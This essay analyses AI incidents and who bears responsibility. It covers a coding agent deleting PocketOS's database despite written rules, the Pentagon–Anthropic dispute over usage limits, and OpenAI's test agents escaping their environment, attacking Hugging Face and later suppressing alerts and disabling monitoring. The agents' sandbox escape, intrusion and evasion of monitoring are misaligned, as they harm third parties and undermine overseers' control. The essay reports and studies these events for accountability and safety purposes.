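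PocketOS can reasonably defend its handling of the token, because Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it and now admits that the process was confusing. PocketOS's handling of backups is harder to defend. It knew that its customers could not work without the database, and it could have stored a copy with another company every night at little cost. Railway could have protected all its customers at once by adding the 48-hour delay to its API. Either company could have cheaply prevented most of the harm without knowing how Claude works internally.

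Crane told ABC News the following week, "I thought we were protected." He still planned to use AI every day.

### Safeguards that rely on one another

Crane's remark points to misplaced reliance. The author's own arithmetic example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much this can matter.

Suppose four firms each have a safeguard that misses 10% of dangerous commands. If the safeguards are independent, so that one failing does not make another more likely to fail, all four miss the same command once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). Now suppose each firm relies on the other three and spends less on its own safeguard, so that each safeguard misses 50%. All four then fail once in 16 cases (0.5⁴), which is 625 times as often. Two safeguards that each miss 10% would be much safer than these four, because both would fail only once in 100 cases.

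Each firm's decision can look sensible at the time. Suppose a successful deletion costs $1 million. If the other three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous commands, a firm that cuts its own miss rate from 50% to 10% prevents an average loss of $400 per dangerous command. If the other three each miss 50%, the same improvement prevents an average loss of $50,000. A firm that wrongly believes the others are careful will therefore neglect its safeguard when it is most valuable.

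Safeguards may also fail together for the same reason, and if they always did, four would be no better than one. Suppose that a single fault disables all four in 5% of cases, and that each fails independently in about 5.3% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses 10% of dangerous commands overall, so a firm that tested only its own would notice nothing unusual. But all four fail together in about one case in 20, which is 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

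Several of PocketOS's protections shared a weakness in this way.

| Protection | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's standing instructions | The model obeying written rules | The agent sent the command anyway |
| PocketOS's project rules | The model obeying written rules | The agent sent the command anyway |
| Railway's token check | Only trusted programs having the token | The API accepted the command |
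| Railway's 48-hour delay | The customer using the website | The API had no delay |
| Backups attached to the volume | The volume still existing | PocketOS could no longer reach them |
| Railway's offsite backups | Separate storage | Out of the agent's reach, but unknown to PocketOS |

The first two rows were both text for the same model to read, although they look like two safeguards from two companies. The offsite backups, by contrast, did not depend on the model, the token or the volume.

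Railway's API now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Railway has also added a delay before their backups are deleted. This works even if the model ignores its rules and the customer has created the wrong token, so it deals with the cause better than another written instruction would. Railway also wants agents to use its new connection service, which needs no token on the customer's computer and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the service with an old token it finds in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

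Railway's changes don't help customers of other hosts, and newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups had saved only part of the data. In September, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

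### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human often takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person ends up protecting the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They misread the situation, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes later. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

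Elish doesn't claim that this happens after every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The machine's operators could not see that anything was wrong, and the public heard about the accidents only after investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes.

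The PocketOS incident was widely publicised, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Some of the response also fits the pattern. By writing of a "rogue customer AI", Cooper places the fault with the customer and the model, while Railway's API appears only as an old endpoint that lacked a feature. Whoever was supervising the agent had no realistic chance to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

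The concept fits poorly in other ways. Before the incident, PocketOS had much more control over its setup than a pilot has over an aircraft's design, since it chose the tool, stored the token and decided where to keep its backups. It is fair to criticise those choices. Crane also told the story first, and most headlines blamed the agent. People in Elish's cases fault the human and excuse the machine, but much of the coverage here did the reverse.

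Blaming the agent also protects companies, because software can't pay compensation or feel shame. Elish notes that Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability in 1996. The written "confession" makes it easier to blame the agent, which appears to accept responsibility. The coverage also confused the companies' roles. Leib's report calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and credits Cursor with the guardrails that Railway introduced.

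Crane proposes, among other remedies, that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a person typing the name of the volume. This would probably have saved his database, but it could create a real moral crumple zone. If an employee has to approve hundreds of commands a day, they will stop reading them closely, and after an accident their employer can point out that they approved the command. Elish describes the same problem in aviation, where pilots pay less attention as automation increases and then have to take over in an emergency. Confirmations should therefore be rare enough for people to take them seriously. A delay during which anyone can undo a deletion avoids the problem, because it does not depend on a tired person noticing the danger in time.

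### What agent makers disclose

A company that wants to know how far it can trust an agent will often find little published evidence. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information, up to the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents. They recorded 45 facts about each agent and gave the makers four weeks to correct the entries, but did not test the agents. The index leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but includes Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks.

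Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The makers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Safety entries were most often empty for agents that businesses use to automate their work (66%, compared with 44% for chat agents).

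Some of these companies may run tests that they don't publish, so an empty entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent. But customers can't rely on tests they know nothing about. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, and many of those had no accompanying safety results.

Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish long safety reports on their models. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety reports, and all four come from companies that also train the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and how much it can do without asking.

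This is close to Crane's mistake of treating the flagship model as a protection. A more useful report for PocketOS would have described tests of the complete coding tool, with a spare token left in a nearby file, and stated how often the agent used the token. Even then, someone at PocketOS would have had to read the report and act on it. Railway had already warned about backups in its documentation, but PocketOS still had no other recent copy.

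## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute the limits on a model's use

PocketOS was a small customer and used Claude on the terms its suppliers offered. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was large enough to demand different terms. In February 2026 it told Anthropic to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it bar a supplier from defence work. One federal court has struck down that decision, but another has upheld a parallel decision under a different law.

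In this case, Anthropic is the developer, the department is the deployer, and contractors such as Palantir, which builds data-analysis software, are integrators. The affected third parties are the people a weapon might hit or a surveillance programme might watch, and they had no part in the negotiations.

### From a contract to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a person's approval. The contract at stake dated from July 2025. It was worth $200 million, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

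In September 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to its October 2026 court filing, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Relations worsened after 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record say Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. The department took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Also in January, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

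On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors, suppliers and partners to stop doing any business with the company. No American company had received the supply-chain risk designation before.

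Hegseth formally determined on 3 March, under two laws, that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington, because one of the laws requires all challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

### The department's case

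The department's argument in principle is about who should decide how the country fights. Any company can decline to sell to the military, but once its product is part of military systems, a refusal can disrupt an operation already under way. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He argues that a company can't reasonably expect the benefits of having its product in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

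This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons, but they have no such power over an AI company. Another supplier might, for example, use the same kind of veto to protect its business in a foreign country, and officials would find it hard to reject that veto if they had accepted Anthropic's.

The department also had a practical worry, because a commander can't safely plan an operation around software that might refuse part of it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum behind the decision, noted that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

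The department couldn't avoid this risk by keeping an old version forever, because that version would fall behind newer models. Every update would include new training by a company that had openly objected to some military uses.

### Anthropic's case

On weapons, Anthropic says that AI isn't yet reliable enough. Even an accurate system could be dangerous. Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would identify 99 of the targets but also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles for targets. If it attacked everything it identified, half of its attacks would hit civilians. As with the sepsis alerts, false alarms make up a large share of all alarms when the thing being detected is rare.

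Soldiers also misidentify targets, so the department could fairly reply that the system only needs to do better than they do. Finding out whether it does would require testing both on the same task.

Anthropic argues that surveillance law is out of date. Watching one person used to take many hours of an officer's time, so the labour involved limited surveillance even where the law did not. A model that can read and combine millions of records overnight removes that limit. A practice could therefore become far more intrusive while remaining lawful, and a promise to allow all lawful uses would cover it. Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

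Anthropic denies that it could sabotage an operation. Its lawyer told the San Francisco court that the Pentagon can review any model before deploying it, and that Anthropic can't change the model, turn it off or see what the military does with it after deployment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Amodei accepted that the department may choose its contractors and offered to help it move to another one. The lawsuits therefore did not seek to force the military to buy Claude.

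This defence makes Anthropic look less threatening, but it also makes the two limits look weak. If Anthropic can neither see a forbidden use nor stop it, the limits depend on the department keeping its word. They still had some value, because officials usually hesitate to breach a signed contract. Anthropic could strengthen them by training the next version of Claude to refuse such tasks, but that would give the department better grounds for its fear, because a limit that the developer can enforce could also interrupt a military operation.

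### What a better model would and wouldn't settle

The disagreement over weapons is partly a factual one about how reliable Claude is. Neither side wants a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle, and Anthropic's stated objection is that Claude can't yet control weapons safely without human approval. A more reliable model would weaken that objection. The two sides could have agreed on a test that Claude had to pass before anyone used it this way, and repeated the test for each new version.

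The disagreement over surveillance is about goals. A more capable model would strengthen Anthropic's objection by making mass surveillance easier. For surveillance, the argument about outdated law is more convincing than Anthropic's belief, reported by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that Claude was unsafe for both uses. Testing the model cannot show how closely a government should watch its citizens, but Congress could answer that question by updating the law.

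Even if the two sides had agreed on how reliable Claude was, they would still have disagreed about who should judge whether that was good enough. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This would be a strong reason for letting the department choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for stopping its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

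### What the contract left open

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the foreseeable cases would cost too much. Some terms also depend on facts that one party can't check. The right to decide in situations the contract doesn't settle is therefore very important.

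*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI systems. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Like a contract, the formula leaves things out. For example, a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase because the formula doesn't mention vases. A human worker with an equally short job description would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill such gaps the way people do.

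Anthropic tries something similar when it trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm. These principles can guide the model in situations that no list of rules covers. But Anthropic chose them, so the model may handle those situations differently from how a general would. That helps explain why the department worried about Claude's training as well as the written contract.

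The usage restriction was the clause that failed in the contract between the two organisations. It prohibited autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but in January a dispute arose over whether it covered an operation already in progress. Sending soldiers to capture a president is not obviously either of these, so the answer would depend on what Claude was doing, which Anthropic couldn't see for itself. Asking a contractor was a natural way to find out, but to the department the question looked like a first step towards a veto.

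The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the contract incomplete because every open question falls to the department, whose own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. A better clause might have given the department the final decision during an operation and guaranteed that Claude would keep working. A neutral person with a security clearance could have reviewed disputed uses afterwards, and Anthropic could have refused to renew the contract if it lost confidence in the department. These terms would have dealt with the fear of interruption, but they wouldn't have been enough if Hegseth objected to any limit stricter than the law.

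### Why two courts reached different results

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, five months after she temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the department.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
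| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or malicious changes | Control over a product that could deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | No back door into deployed models | New training in each version |
| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Too little, too late | Enough, although it came afterwards |
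| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider ban | Upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain |

The two rulings differ first because they apply different laws. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority gave "manipulate" a broad dictionary meaning that includes skilfully controlling something. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that they made no difference. Bot Mutiny explains that the two rulings are compatible on this point, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252.

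The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply Claude only days before calling it a danger. Officials also kept discussing possible uses of Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Lin thought this behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

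Judge Lin considered material from outside the department's official record. The majority, however, said that national security assessments call for "more deference" to the department, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Lin's case also included measures that are harder to explain as a dispute over one contract, such as Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

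In response to the claim that Anthropic has no back door, the majority reasonably argued that a developer doesn't need one if it trains every new version, and the department will eventually need new versions. But this is true of every developer. Lin wrote that Claude was no riskier than "any other ‘black box’ artificial intelligence model", so replacing it with another company's model would remove a supplier that had announced its objections in advance, but not the risk of an unexpected refusal.

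Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the act covers deceptive attempts to subvert a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. One argument for the majority's reading is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that statements by members of Congress about the act also point to a narrower purpose.

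Henderson's reading would leave developers freer to set safety limits. Under the majority's reading, almost any built-in refusal could count as control that denies a customer some use of the product. The act also requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted a complete break with Anthropic because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. If courts accept that reason easily, the requirement won't protect many suppliers.

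### After the September ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

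Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings make a rehearing more plausible. In October, the government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was also still pending before a different appeals court.

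Congress could settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July a defence bill included language that would prohibit designating an American company for declining contract terms. This would help Anthropic only if it covered the 2018 act, because Lin has already struck down the designation under Section 3252.

### When the customer can choose another supplier

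The department began moving to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said that by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was putting models from OpenAI and Google on its classified networks with little disruption. He had reason to make the move sound easy, but the move still shows that the department had alternatives.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February ban. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. But OpenAI said it would run the model in its own cloud with its own safeguards, which would give it more practical control than Anthropic says it had over Claude. Anthropic's written limits went further than the law, but the company couldn't enforce them. Google presumably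 faced the same demand, because Hegseth's January instruction applied to the department's AI contracts in general.

A customer that can switch suppliers can avoid a limit on a model's use if just one capable supplier is willing to drop it. Suppose each supplier independently has a 70% chance of insisting on the limit, a figure invented for illustration. With one supplier, the limit holds 70% of the time. With four, it holds only if all four insist, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

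Real suppliers influence one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and pressure from staff could make other companies more willing to refuse the department's demands. The designation pushes them the other way. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million, but the company presented evidence that the designation put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business at risk. A smaller developer might not survive that, so it would probably give in before the department threatened it.

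Switching suppliers weakens some limits more than others. If no model can reliably tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, a new supplier won't solve the department's problem, however permissive its contract. A supplier whose model is much better than the others can also hold out longer, and the department's continuing interest in Mythos suggests Anthropic still had some of this bargaining power. Limits are most vulnerable when they rule out something a rival's model can do just as well. The limit on mass surveillance is a likely example, since such surveillance mainly requires reading and sorting large amounts of text.

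Usage policies therefore work best when the developer can monitor a customer and can do without its business. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy without losing much business, although it didn't notice the problem until PIRG reported it. Anthropic couldn't monitor the Pentagon's use, and refusing its demands meant risking a much greater loss. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would apply to the department whichever model it bought, and no supplier would lose business by complying. It would also meet the department's objection to private companies having a veto, because elected representatives would set the limits.

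## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, and each company holds half the facts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, whereas OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. Even so, OpenAI didn't learn that its models were responsible until about a week after the break-in ended.

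The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were apparently looking for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Hugging Face was an affected third party, although OpenAI was also one of its customers.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets that people download.

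### What each company knew, and when

The timeline below draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No known warning |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue | No known warning |
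| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | No known warning |
| 6–7 July | Told the service's maker about a flaw, then restarted its cybersecurity tests | No known warning |
| 11–13 July | Did not notice the break-in | Intruder active in its systems |
| 16 July | Had not linked its agents to the break-in | Announced that it had stopped an attack by an unknown AI agent system |
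| 17 July | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Still did not know whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to start shutting down the test | Still did not know whose agents they were |
| 20 July | Reported stolen credentials it had found | Replied that it had already cancelled two of them |
| 21 July | Announced that its models were responsible | Was investigating jointly with OpenAI |

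The exchange on 20 July showed what had happened. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials, which work like passwords, among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with a break-in to its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

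Much of this evidence existed three days earlier, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so it had no reason to compare the attack with its own records. Hugging Face's public disclosure did not list the accounts or addresses the attacker had used. Such a list might have prompted someone at OpenAI to check.

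The delay also hurt OpenAI. On 19 July, the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. If the two companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test before this happened.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the State of California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The timeline partly supports both accounts. OpenAI noticed on its own that agents were attacking its internal systems, but it needed Hugging Face's reply to connect those agents to the break-in.

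### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

Between late May and early July, OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. A week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered, according to OpenAI's report. Unequal knowledge can therefore leave a safety gap within one company as well as between companies.

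On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI seems to have seen the problem mainly as faulty software. It took the damaged service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still had the same task and were just as persistent. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

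The company is now writing rules on what behaviour staff must report, which teams must join the response, and who can stop a test or tell outsiders that it may have affected them. It has also expanded software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

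In hindsight, OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert did arrive on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the test continue. The rule about pausing therefore matters more than the extra alerts, because it changes what staff do when they are unsure.

Monitoring can also fail. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

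### Safeguards that block defenders

Safeguards meant to prevent such attacks hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, so the company used AI models to analyse it. It first tried leading commercial models, but this meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

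Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had blocked it, and stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

At the time, Hugging Face observed that no usage policy bound the attacker, while such policies repeatedly hindered its own investigators. It guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed. In fact, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for a test.

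A developer can't easily fix this by writing a better filter. Suppose someone sends a model attack code and asks what it does and which passwords it can steal. An investigator might ask this to find out what the company has lost, and a criminal might send an identical request to get the code working. The investigator could explain that they work in security, but the criminal could say the same. This is another case of unequal knowledge, since the customer knows why they are asking and the developer sees only the text.

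Verified access is meant to supply the missing fact. The developer checks who a customer is and what work they do before relaxing its safeguards for that account. OpenAI already had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the incident.

Verifying customers can let many more defenders' requests through while letting through few more from attackers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that defenders send 950 requests about attack code and attackers send 50, and that a filter blocks 90% of these requests, whoever sends them. It blocks 855 requests from defenders and lets through 5 from attackers. Now suppose the developer exempts verified customers, who account for 80% of the defenders' requests and, because of mistakes in checking, 2% of the attackers'. The filter now blocks only 171 of the defenders' requests, and about 6 of the attackers' requests get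 through instead of 5.

That trade may not be as good as it looks, because a verified account gives reliable help with any number of requests, which may make the extra attacker unusually dangerous. Criminals would also have more reason to steal such accounts. OpenAI's agents made heavy use of credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed, so after verifying a customer, the developer would have to keep watching for unusual use of the account.

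A company that applies for access on the day of an attack may also have to wait while the intruder is still active. Smaller companies may not know that such programmes exist, or may lack the documents to prove they do security work. Even a verified customer has to send its stolen passwords and private records to another firm, which may itself be involved in the incident. If OpenAI was one of the providers Hugging Face tried, Hugging Face was sending evidence of the attack to the company whose models had carried it out, and neither company knew this.

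Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to check it before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. This is sound advice for companies with the staff and computers to follow it, but others will still depend on commercial models and so need verified access before an attack begins.

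### Other companies drawn in

Several companies that had no part in the test also became involved. JFrog makes Artifactory, the internal service that the agents misused. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog could not see what was happening there. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the damage, and about others later. Willison (2026) wrote on 28 July that JFrog's release notes for a new version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

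It is well-established custom in the software industry that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker repairs it before the details become public. OpenAI did this promptly, which helped JFrog protect its other customers. But there was no similar custom for warning a company that an AI agent might attack it. OpenAI's report mentions no warning to Hugging Face before the break-in, although OpenAI's agents had used other people's credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site in May.

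Modal rents out computers on which customers run their own software. The agents broke into one customer's application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its platform remained secure. The customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, which may have seemed harmless for software used to test AI models.

The agents found a password in a public archive of leaked text. It belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and the agents used that person's account to store stolen data. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the agents used four accounts on four services in all during the incident. The agents only read material in two of them.

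They also found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset hosted by Hugging Face. The account holders should have kept the credentials private, but Hugging Face was better placed to find them because it can search every public dataset for credentials to its own service. An account holder may not realise that a credential has leaked until somebody uses it.

### California sues over what OpenAI disclosed

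California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to rights that the whole community shares. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a weak environment without proper oversight.

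Much of the complaint is about disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. OpenAI allegedly replied with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

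OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, created a framework for disclosing further cases and cooperated with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, and the published reply doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27. The gap is hard to judge without a description of each incident, because "loss of control" might cover anything from opening a forbidden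 web page to breaking into a company.

The independent report supplies only some of the missing facts. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the test continue, and the days OpenAI took to connect the two investigations.

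California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who read a misleading assurance. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

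California is relying on general laws even though it has an AI safety law, SB 53. That law did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it after vetoing a broader bill. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, as reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may simply want to repair its reputation, but a company under pressure to disclose its own failures also has good reason to want its rivals to have the same duty.

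### What a shared reporting system would change

Aviation once faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

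In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately.

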